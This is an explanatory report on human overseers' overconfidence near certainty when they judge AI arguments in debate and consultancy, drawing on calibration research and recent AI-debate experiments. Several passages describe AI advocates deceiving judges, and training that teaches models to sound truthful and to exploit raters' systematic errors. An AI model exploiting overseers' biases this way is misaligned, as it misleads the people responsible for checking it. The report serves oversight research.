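# Correcting Human Overseers' Overconfidence at Extreme Probabilities When They Judge AI Arguments

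## What a judge of AI arguments is asked to do, and why near-certainty matters

Companies that build AI systems, and the people who inspect those systems, depend on human judges who read an answer, or an argument for it, and state how likely the answer is to be true. Judges who state very high probabilities tend to be overconfident. Someone who says "99%" about a thousand claims should be wrong about ten of them, but most people who use that number freely are wrong about many more. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied this overconfidence for decades. It now matters for AI because of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors do.

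In an experiment at New York University, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. One question was whether Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans to use them as scapegoats for his own plans or to cause trouble for the Americans. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had the full text and was told to argue for the scapegoat answer. The judge started at 50%, asked twice for more evidence, and stayed at 50% both times. GPT-4's third argument included three quotations about getting a writer to Stockholm, none of which mentions Cubans or guns. The judge then entered 99% without comment.

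The answer was right. In another session, two people argued over a different story, and the judge wrote "I'm not sure who I believe at this point" while leaning 67% one way. One round later, the judge went to 99% and was wrong. The researchers picked both transcripts by hand, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Why people judge AI output at all

Much of the demand for judges comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to earn high ones. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that human labels are expensive and that machine labels can be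 brittle or exploitable.

The expense pushes developers towards automated judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes handing much of the oversight to cheaper AI systems, which act as judges during training and monitors after release. But people are still involved. Michael and colleagues' sketch of how to build an AI judge starts with collecting verdicts from skilled human judges to train it on. An AI judge that learns to reproduce people's stated probabilities may well reproduce their overconfidence too.

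People also judge arguments to decide whether to approve a system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one in which the developer must show that the system's error rate stays below some bound ε, and that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that argument.

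UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda gives the fullest statement of the problem. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality somebody could in principle establish, though perhaps not by inspection. In one of the agenda's examples, a rater reading code may have no idea whether it will run. The model knows more about the task than its human raters and any AI assistants they have, yet the raters' verdicts shape the model. The agenda's question is how to design the process so that raters' prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots do as little damage as possible.

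Collecting more ratings averages out much of raters' random error, but not systematic errors, which lean the same way. A model in training can learn to produce whatever triggers those errors. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that biases known from psychology experiments, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, already distort the feedback that trains commercial systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges who believe an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't.

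### Debate and consultancy

Researchers mostly study human judges of AI arguments in two set-ups. In a debate, two advocates argue opposite answers before a judge. The New York version begins with the judge stating a starting probability. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the two debaters take turns. A debater's turn runs to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verified quotations from the story. On each turn the judge can ask questions, and must give an updated probability that both debaters see. The judge decides when to stop, and the last probability stands as the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more compact form. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each and about 100 words a turn.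 Judges picked an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once before reading the debate and once after. (Such a rating is not quite a probability. With two possible answers, nobody should give the one they picked less than 50%, yet the rating goes down to 0.)

In a consultancy, one advocate argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The judge sees both possible answers and knows that the consultant may be defending the wrong one. In the New York experiment, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time and had double the space per turn, so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate. With no opposing advocate, the judge alone had to draw out contrary evidence. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a single source that sometimes tries to mislead. They note that an ordinary model may be right well over half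 the time. The Pashkov verdict came from a consultancy.

### Calibration, discrimination and odds

The verdict in the Pashkov case can't show by itself whether 99% was a mistake, because calibration is the agreement between stated probability and frequency across many verdicts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, define it over the long run: of all the statements to which a well-calibrated judge gives 80%, 80% turn out true. The judge is overconfident if only 70% of them do, and underconfident if 95% do.

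Discrimination is the separate ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Ten invented judgements illustrate how much better a judge can be at one ability than the other. The answer key records which claims are true, and each number is the judge's stated probability that the claim is true.

| Claim | Answer key | Cautious judge | Bold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 50% | 99% |
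| 2 | true | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | true | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | true | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | true | 50% | 1% |
| 6 | false | 50% | 99% |
| 7 | false | 50% | 1% |
| 8 | false | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | false | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | false | 50% | 1% |

Ten verdicts are too few to measure a judge's accuracy, so each row here stands for a hundred similar claims. The cautious judge is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims given 50% are true, but is no help in deciding which claims are true. The bold judge sorts the claims well, but only 80% of those given 99% are true, and 20% of those given 1% are true. The bold judge's error is over-extremity, which means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the judge's accuracy warrants. The error is the same whether the judge dismisses a true claim at 1% or endorses a false one at 99%.

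The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two qualities arithmetically, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out. Start from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. Group the verdicts by stated probability. For group $t$, let $r_t$ be the stated probability, $c_t$ the share of claims that were true and $n_t$ the number of verdicts. With $N$ verdicts in all and an overall share $\bar{c}$ of true claims,

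$$\text{Brier} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (r_t - c_t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (c_t - \bar{c})^2.$$

The first term depends only on the mix of claims. The second is the penalty for poor calibration. The third, which Murphy called resolution, is the credit for discrimination. The cautious judge scores 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. The bold judge scores 0.25 + 0.036 − 0.09, or about 0.196. Replacing each of the bold judge's 99%s with 80% and each 1% with 20% removes the calibration penalty and improves the score to 0.16, although the judge has learned nothing new about any claim. No such substitution helps the cautious judge, who gave every claim the same number. Someone else can correct a judge's calibration afterward from records, but discrimination has to come from the judge or from better arguments.

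Near certainty, odds are more useful than percentages, which squeeze large differences into a few points. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The table below uses natural logarithms, and its last column assumes a well-calibrated judge.

| Stated probability | Odds | Log-odds | Expected errors per 1,000 cases |
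|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 | 50 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 1 |

On the log-odds scale, where 50% is zero, the steps from 50% to 90%, from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9% are all about the same size. Each of the last two steps cuts the expected errors to a tenth.

Odds also show how much evidence a change of mind requires. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 50% to 99% therefore takes evidence that is 99 times likelier if the claim is true. The judge in the Pashkov case treated GPT-4's three messages as 99 times likelier to come from a consultant defending the right answer than from one defending the wrong answer. It's hard to see how quotations about a trip to Stockholm could be such strong evidence,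 since a competent advocate could find something similar for either side.

### Why errors at the top of the scale matter most

The New York team ran the Pashkov question again with a human consultant, who argued for the wrong answer. After a long exchange, the judge gave that answer 60% and wrote "Not super confident". That verdict was wrong too, but it did little harm, because anyone who reads "60%" knows the question is still open and can ask a second judge or find somebody who has read the story. After a verdict of 99%, the developer rewards the output or approves the system, and nobody checks again. The confidence at which to stop checking and act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Michael and colleagues also found their judges overconfident between 90% and 100% in every set-up they tried.

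The same amount of overconfidence does more damage when the judge's stated confidence is higher. Suppose a judge is right nine percentage points less often than stated. At 60% confidence, the judge makes 490 errors per thousand verdicts instead of 400, and anyone relying on the verdicts already expected hundreds. At 99%, the judge makes 100 errors instead of 10. A plan that allows for 10 errors then has to cope with ten times as many, and nobody can tell this from the verdicts alone.

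How bad this is depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes confident errors. Under the Brier score, the bold judge does comfortably better than the cautious one. The New York experiment instead scored its judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. On that scale, a wrong verdict loses 1.3 points at 60% confidence and 6.6 at 99%. Ignoring the penalty for rounds, the bold judge averages −1.34 despite being right on eight claims out of ten, because the two misses are so confident. This is worse than the −1 that the cautious judge gets by saying 50% every time.

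Training can magnify the effect further. UK AISI's agenda includes the idea of weighting each training signal by the rater's confidence, which makes sense if confidence tracks accuracy. But if the weights followed log-odds, one wrong verdict at 99% would push the model in the wrong direction about as much as eleven wrong verdicts at 60%.

Michael and colleagues are not too worried about judges who end a debate undecided, since a judge who honestly reports 55% lets the process fail gracefully. They think debate remains useful as long as judges can avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". Exploitability makes overconfidence a harder problem here than in weather forecasting. The weather doesn't adapt to a forecaster's overconfidence, but AI arguments can come from a process that rewards whatever convinced earlier judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such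 optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states the difficulty more formally. Suppose people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly. That assumption means little unless we specify which questions, because debaters trained to win could steer towards questions that fall almost entirely within that fraction. A judge with a 1% error rate on ordinary questions might then be wrong on most of the questions a trained debater raises.

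There are several possible remedies for over-extremity: showing judges their own record, training them, paying them by a scoring rule, adjusting their probabilities afterwards, and pooling the estimates of several judges. Each remedy must work above 90%, where errors are rare and data are scarce, as well as in the middle of the scale. A correction developed on ordinary claims must also still work when the arguments come from a system that has learned what persuades people.

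## Why people are wrong too often when they are almost certain

The most direct evidence on near-certainty long predates debates with AI. *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), by the Oregon psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports five experiments on how often people are wrong when they say they are sure. Researchers have argued over how to explain the results ever since.

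### Five experiments on certainty

In the first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions in four formats. In one, they supplied their own answer to a question such as what absinthe is. In another, they gave the probability that a statement was true, such as that absinthe is a precious stone. The other two formats offered a pair of answers. People either picked one and gave it a probability from 50% to 100%, or gave a probability from 0% to 100% for an answer the researchers had singled out. The format made little difference. Answers that people gave a probability of 100% were right 72% to 83% of the time, and answers they gave a probability of 0% were true 20% to 30% of the time.

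Perhaps people who answered 1.00 meant something like 97% and rounded up. The second experiment therefore used odds, which have no upper limit, so people could distinguish "sure" from "very sure". They judged which of two causes of death kills more Americans and gave the odds that they were right. People were well calibrated up to odds of about 3 to 1. As their odds rose from there to 100 to 1, their accuracy hardly improved. The last column of this table shows their actual accuracy as odds.

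| Stated odds | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy | Odds the accuracy supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

Even the extreme odds carried some information, since people were right more often at a million to one than at a hundred to one. But calibration was terrible. Between those two levels, the stated odds grew ten-thousandfold, while the odds supported by people's record grew about threefold.

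In the third experiment, the researchers tried to fix this by giving people a 20-minute lecture on probabilities, odds and calibration before they answered the questions. The lecture had a limited effect, and confident errors remained common. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments on other kinds of judgement, in which participants were also almost uniformly overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult.

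People might still not have meant their odds seriously, so the fourth experiment tested this with a bet on every answer to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The participant would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each one, right or wrong, the experimenter would also draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, pay the participant a dollar if it was red, and put it back. The chance of drawing a red chip is 1 in 51, the same as the chance of error at odds of 50 to 1. Anyone whose odds were honest and well calibrated should break even or come out ahead, because many of the answers had odds far above 50 to 1.

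People were willing to play, and in the fifth experiment they played for real money. Of the 387 answers given odds of 50 to 1 or more, 46 (11.9%) were wrong, while 387 draws from the bag would yield between seven and eight red chips on average. At those rates, a player pays about six dollars for every dollar received. Because people accepted these stakes, indifference to the consequences does not explain why they stated such odds.

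The researchers also checked whether a few deceptive questions, which lead most people to the wrong answer, were responsible for the errors. In the third experiment, when people gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, 73.9% of their answers to deceptive questions were wrong, compared with 8.9% of their answers to other questions. A judge's error rate therefore depends heavily on how many deceptive questions come up. But even on the other questions, these people, who had heard the lecture, were wrong more than four times as often as odds of 50 to 1 imply.

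### Steps of reasoning that go unchecked

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation is that what feels like a memory is often a conclusion that people have pieced together from fragments without noticing. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia as an example of a deceptive item. Somebody may correctly remember how much the Irish depended on potatoes, then wrongly infer that potatoes are native to Ireland, too quickly to doubt the inference. Rechecking the remembered facts won't expose the mistake, because those facts are correct.

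This explanation predicts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, the unnoticed step leads to the wrong answer one time in ten. More evidence of the same kind will raise the person's confidence from 100:1 to 10,000:1, but it can't raise their accuracy above 90%. The results of the second experiment look roughly like this, with accuracy rising only from 81% to 90% while the stated odds rise a thousandfold. A judge makes the same kind of omission when they check every line of an AI's argument but leave out the chance that the argument as a whole is flawed.

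According to this account, people overlook some ways of being wrong. It doesn't specify how many, so a ceiling of either 80% or 98% would have been consistent with it.

### Slips between the belief and the number

A judge with perfectly calibrated beliefs can still look overconfident at the top of the scale if there is some random error in turning beliefs into numbers. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, arrived at this idea from a contradiction between two lines of research. Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions sorted judgements by the objective probability of the event and concluded that people are too cautious. Calibration researchers sorted judgements by the stated probability and concluded that people are overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalysed three studies and found that the same data gave either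 result, depending on how they sorted the judgements. A model in which people report their true judgements with random error added also produced both patterns.

In an invented example, a judge considers 1,000 claims at each of three levels of belief, 80%, 90% and 99%, and these beliefs are perfectly calibrated. The judge writes down the level they believe 60% of the time, one level too high 20% of the time, and one level too low 20% of the time. At 99% there is no higher level, so the judge writes 99% when they would otherwise have gone too high.

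The verdicts of "99%" then come from two places. There are 800 claims that the judge really believed at 99%, of which 792 are true, and 200 that the judge believed at 90%, of which 180 are true. Altogether 972 out of 1,000 are true, so the judge makes 28 errors where the number promises 10. At 90%, slips arrive from both sides and nearly cancel out:

$$600 \times 0.90 + 200 \times 0.99 + 200 \times 0.80 = 898.$$

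The judge makes 102 errors in 1,000 verdicts instead of 100, a difference nobody would notice. The overconfidence is concentrated at the highest ratings, because a claim placed there by mistake can only have belonged lower. When claims are grouped by their true probability instead of by the judge's rating, the same judge looks underconfident. Claims that had a 99% chance of being true received an average rating of 97.2%.

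Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, fitted a model of this kind to almost 40,000 answers to two-choice questions from their own laboratory. The model had one adjustable number, the size of the slips, and came close to reproducing the whole calibration curve, including the shortfall at 100%. Their estimate of the error variance, 0.02, corresponds to a typical slip of about 14 percentage points, which is enough to turn 85% into 99%.

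Random errors in reporting confidence are a weaker explanation for the most extreme odds in the 1977 experiments. If these errors alone made 10% of the million-to-one answers wrong, about two in five of all the million-to-one answers would have to come from people who were really only 75% confident. People do use large numbers loosely, but it's hard to believe they would give million-to-one odds when they were 75% confident and then bet on them. Random error can also affect beliefs as they form, and a model that included both kinds of error could explain more of the wrong answers.

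### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, proposed that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, or how striking it is, and too little to its weight, or how far it can be trusted. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe strength as how extreme the information is and weight as its statistical reliability. In a reference letter, the strength is how warm the praise is, and the weight is how well the writer knows the candidate.

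The difference is easiest to see with a coin. Imagine a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, when nobody knows which side. Five spins give five heads. A second coin of the same kind gives 19 heads and 14 tails in 33 spins. The first result looks much more impressive, being 100% heads against 58%. But each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of heads over tails counts. The surplus is five in both cases. Starting from even odds, both results give

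$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 88%. To reach 99% would take a surplus of twelve.

Tversky reported that people are overconfident when evidence is high in strength and low in weight, and underconfident in the reverse case. So near-certainty should be least trustworthy when it rests on a little evidence that all points one way, like the five heads. It should be more trustworthy when it rests on a lot of mildly favourable evidence, and perhaps people should then be even more confident than they are.

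This explanation applies more directly than the others to someone reading an argument. A passage that seems to settle the question is strong evidence in Griffin and Tversky's sense, but its weight depends on things the judge usually can't see, such as how many other passages the advocate read and rejected before finding it. So two verdicts of 99% from the same judge may deserve quite different treatment.

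### Hard questions and easy ones

People are more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, and they are often underconfident on very easy sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. On two-choice questions, overconfidence tends to change to underconfidence where people get about 75% right. This is a problem for overseeing AI systems because the cases that need a judge are the hard ones.

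Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic. Part of it comes from the ends of the probability scale. Somebody who gets every question right can't be overconfident, and somebody who gets half of them right can't be underconfident if the lowest probability they can give is 50%. These limits, combined with random errors in reporting, are enough to produce a hard-easy pattern.

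Another part comes from using the same number, accuracy, to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose a judge is 75% confident and, in the long run, 75% accurate on every set of questions. By luck, the judge gets 70% on one set and 80% on another. The first set then looks hard and the judge looks overconfident on it, while the second looks easy and the judge looks underconfident, though only luck differs. The remedy is to split each set in two, measuring difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other. In 17 groups of participants from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, difficulty at first accounted for 51% of the variation in overconfidence. After corrections for the ends of the scale and for the double use of accuracy, it accounted for 6%. Juslin and colleagues are cautious about the 6% figure because the assumptions behind the corrections add up.

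Whether or not the effect is an artefact, somebody who relies on verdicts of 99% should expect more errors among them when the questions are hard. Real near-certainty is rarer on a harder set, so suppose the invented judge from before now believes 3,000 claims at 90% for every 1,000 believed at 99%. The judge slips as often as before, but 600 of the 1,400 verdicts of "99%" are now really 90%s. The error rate among those verdicts rises from 28 per thousand to 49, even though the judge is no worse at judging or reporting.

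### Whether the questions are to blame

A more radical objection is that overconfidence comes from the way psychologists choose their questions. Quiz questions tend to have surprising answers. Almost everyone gets it wrong when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, which makes that a more likely quiz question than whether Berlin or Rome is. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) built a theory on this point in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. Their theory is that people who don't know an answer rely on cues that have worked well for them. To decide which of two German cities is larger, for instance, they might ask which has a football team in the top league. In West Germany in 1988, when only one of the two cities had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. A person who relies on this cue and feels 91% confident is perfectly calibrated over all such pairs, but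 will look overconfident if someone picks out the pairs for which the cue fails.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the general-knowledge questions, they averaged 66.7% confidence and got 52.9% right. On the city pairs, they averaged 70.8% confidence and got 71.7% right, so the overconfidence disappeared.

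Griffin and Tversky objected that the random pairs were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference. They tested people on three hard topics about American states, on which people got between 49% and 68% right, and found overconfidence again. Juslin and colleagues then collected all the studies they could find, with 95 results for selected questions and 35 for randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. When they compared only hard sets, with accuracy at 65% in both groups, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. So selection added to overconfidence beyond the effect of difficulty, but some overconfidence remained on the hard sets of random questions.

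All these figures are averages over the whole scale, which can hide overconfidence near certainty. On the random city pairs, Gigerenzer and colleagues' students were underconfident at low levels of confidence and overconfident at high ones, and the two cancelled out. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 90.8% of the time. That is far better than the 72.4% on the general-knowledge questions, but they still made 92 errors per thousand answers where there should be none. The theory allows for these errors, because Gigerenzer and colleagues suppose that people say "100%" when they think they remember the answer directly, without using cues, and memory sometimes fails.

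With the deceptive questions removed from the 1977 experiments, people who gave odds of 50 to 1 were also wrong too often, at 8.9% of the time. The rate would have been 2% or less if quiz-setters' preference for surprising questions were the only cause. This test was lenient, because an ordinary mix of questions contains some that mislead people, and the researchers had set those aside. Selection therefore explains a large part of the errors people make when they are nearly certain, and most or all of their average overconfidence on easy to moderately hard questions, but it doesn't explain the remaining error rate of about 9%. Unchecked steps, failures of memory and random slips all could, but the data don't show in what proportions.

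### Matching the remedy to the cause

There is only thin evidence that people who overlook steps in their reasoning become less overconfident when they are made to look for what could be wrong. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found a marked improvement when people listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing, but only a small one when they chose first and then wrote down one reason against their choice. Gigerenzer and colleagues put the smaller effect at two percentage points of overconfidence, and note that a later replication found no effect. A general warning does even less. When Gigerenzer and colleagues had half of their own students read a notice that most people overestimate their knowledge, those students' average confidence was indistinguishable from that of the others.

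The students' own estimates make this less puzzling. After the students had answered all the questions, the researchers asked them to estimate how many of their answers at each confidence level were right. The table combines the two sets of questions.

| Stated confidence | Students' later estimate of the share right | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| 91–99% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
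| 81–90% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 71–80% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| 61–70% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 51–60% | 53.7% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 56.3% |

The students knew that some of the answers they had called certain were wrong. They guessed that 7% were, which was closer to the true 11% than the 0% implied by their stated certainty. In a second experiment, the researchers told a new group of 97 students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be right. Afterwards, 67 of them still estimated that some of their 100% answers were wrong. In interviews, most explained that they had been certain of each answer. They knew that a few would turn out wrong, but not which ones, so they had no reason to lower any particular number.

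A rule that lowers all their verdicts of 100% together could help people in that position, who don't need to hear that overconfidence exists. They could apply the rule themselves after seeing their record, or somebody else could apply it for them. Asking how many out of a hundred such verdicts would be wrong may also get a more realistic answer than asking about one verdict at a time. The lower rows of the table are a reason for caution, though, because the students' estimates there were too low by as much as ten points. The students may simply have lowered all their estimates, which happened to help near the top.

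Random slips call for different treatment. Training a judge to be less confident doesn't help if their beliefs are sound and only their reported numbers vary randomly. It might even make them underconfident in the middle of the scale, where the slips were already cancelling out. Averaging several reports, from one judge or from many, helps because independent slips tend to offset each other. It also helps to move extreme numbers back towards the middle afterwards, by an amount that depends on how noisy the judge is.

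Neither of these does much about striking but flimsy evidence. If Griffin and Tversky are right, a uniform correction reduces confidence too little in verdicts that rest on one striking passage and too much in verdicts that rest on a lot of unremarkable evidence that agrees. The judge needs information about the weight of the evidence: how much material the advocate could choose from, whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and how often an advocate for the wrong answer could have produced evidence that looks just as good.

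A judge's record is a guide only to questions of the same kind, which limits all of these corrections. If we corrected Gigerenzer and colleagues' students using their results on the general-knowledge questions, every "100%" would become 72%. That would be far too low for the random city pairs, where 91% of those answers were right. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a correction based on the city pairs would lead us to expect 9 errors in every 100 certain answers on the general-knowledge questions, when there would be 28.

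## How people judging debates and single advisers err when they are sure

The people in the quiz experiments relied only on their own memory and reasoning. Someone judging AI arguments also has one or two advocates trying to change their mind, which could make their near-certainty more or less trustworthy. Since 2023, several experiments have recorded both how confident such judges were and whether they were right.

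### The New York experiment

Michael and colleagues made the first clear measurement of the problem, using 413 sessions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The nineteen people who served as both advocates and judges were twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, but every reader with unlimited time got them right. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct, so nearly all their later confidence came from the session.

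| Advocates and set-up | Sessions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score, without the penalty for rounds | Score for stating the average accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

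The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting final verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with more weight given to bands with more verdicts. An error of 0.11 means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by 11 points on average, but it doesn't show in which direction or where on the scale.

The researchers plotted the probabilities that judges gave on every turn, because there were too few final verdicts to use alone. Judges were overconfident between 90% and 100% in all four set-ups, but below 90% they were overconfident in human consultancy and underconfident in human debate. Moving every probability in the human debates towards 50% would therefore have improved calibration above 90% and worsened it below.

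In human debates, judges whose final confidence was 95% or more were right 88% of the time. They were therefore wrong in 12% of cases, when their confidence implied at most 5%. The 88% figure is rough, because chance alone could move it by about five points either way even if all 154 debates had ended that confidently, and by more if fewer did.

The last two columns of the table, calculated approximately from the published averages, show how much confident errors lowered judges' scores. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time but still scored slightly worse than −1, the score for always saying 50%. Had they given the same answers with 74% confidence each time, they would have scored −0.83. Their overconfidence cancelled the whole benefit of what they had learned from the consultants, whereas judges of human debates kept most of the benefit of what they had learned.

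These judges already had several of the usual remedies for overconfidence. The score rewarded honest probabilities, and a leaderboard ranked judges by their average. Before submitting a probability, they could see a bar graph of the score they would get if either answer were correct, so a judge about to enter 99% could see the penalty for being wrong. They learned the right answer immediately after each session, and the group later met to discuss debates that had gone wrong. They were still overconfident when they gave probabilities near 100%. Because every judge had the same help, the experiment can't show whether they would have been more overconfident without it. They also had no money at stake, since the researchers paid them by the hour whatever their score.

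The comparison between debate and consultancy also has a weakness, because the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and GPT-4 in July. By then the mix of judges had changed, and those who remained had more practice with human debates than with anything else. The ten-point difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was still statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who was judging, but only just (p = 0.0487).

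### How much to blame on faulty questions

Some of the judges' confident errors may have been errors in the answer key. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated how correct the official answer was. They considered 10% of the answers completely arguable and another 3% wrong to some degree. Counting an arguable answer as right half the time, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time.

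Faulty questions could explain much of the apparent overconfidence. If they were just as common among the verdicts of 95% or more, a judge who was right about the story 95% of the time would match the key about 88% of the time, as the judges did. Some overconfidence would remain, because many of these verdicts must have been above 95%, but much less than the raw figure suggests.

The true effect may have been smaller. The researchers checked the wrong verdicts by hand and attributed 13% of those in human debates to bad questions. From the percentages they report, that is 3 of 24 mistakes, whereas an accuracy ceiling of 92.5% should have produced 11 or 12 by itself. They also suggest that the ceiling may be too low, because debaters could often guess the question writer's intended answer even when they disagreed with it. If bad questions caused the same share of errors at 95% confidence and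 above, removing them would raise accuracy there from 88% to only about 89%.

The judges had to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and the researchers had explained to them how the questions were created. A well-calibrated judge would therefore have allowed for mistakes in the answer key. In real oversight, such mistakes make judges look worse than they are, so anyone who measures confident errors should have somebody recheck the key for the verdicts that count as errors.

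### Stopping as soon as they feel sure

A third of the mistakes in human debates involved bad timing. In 25% of all the mistakes, the judge ended the debate after a single round. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and immediately ended the debate.

Both habits remove the main advantage of a debate. A judge who stops after one round has read two opening statements but no reply to either, and one who switches and then stops is relying on new reasoning that neither debater has had a chance to attack. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations.

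Judges had a small incentive to stop, because each extra round lowered their score by 0.05 points. The researchers deliberately kept this penalty low. They calculated that a judge at 90% confidence would gain from another round even if it raised that confidence by only two percentage points. They suspect that judges also took into account the time and effort another round would require.

Overconfidence probably contributed as well, because judges who are too sure see little reason to look for information that would make them less sure. A judge who says 99% and believes it expects to lose only about 0.08 points to the remaining doubt. Even a round that settled the question completely could gain no more than that, so giving up 0.05 points for an ordinary round hardly seems worthwhile. But if judges who say 99% are really right 88% of the time, their expected loss is about 0.81 points, and another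 round is well worth the 0.05.

Other mistakes had nothing to do with timing, though one mistake could have several causes. In 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the debater defending the right answer. In 29%, the other debater exploited a false intuition the judge held. In 46%, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. This last problem makes it harder for a debate to catch errors, because a judge can't easily notice evidence that neither side has mentioned.

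The mistakes in human consultancies were different. In 52% of these mistakes, the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so the reasonable accuracy in the table's last row partly reflects how poor GPT-4 was at deception. Today's models argue far better than GPT-4 did, so the human consultants may be a better guide to how often today's models would deceive a judge.

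### A second experiment, with a scale that ended at 95%

A few months later, a larger experiment on the same collection of stories found judges underconfident. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models do all the arguing. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the judge saw the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one paid judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies.

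Each judge could question the debaters in some debates and only read a finished transcript in others. When they only read the transcript, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Confidence was capped at 95%, and judges must have been less confident than that in many of these verdicts, so they were more accurate in them than their stated confidence implied.

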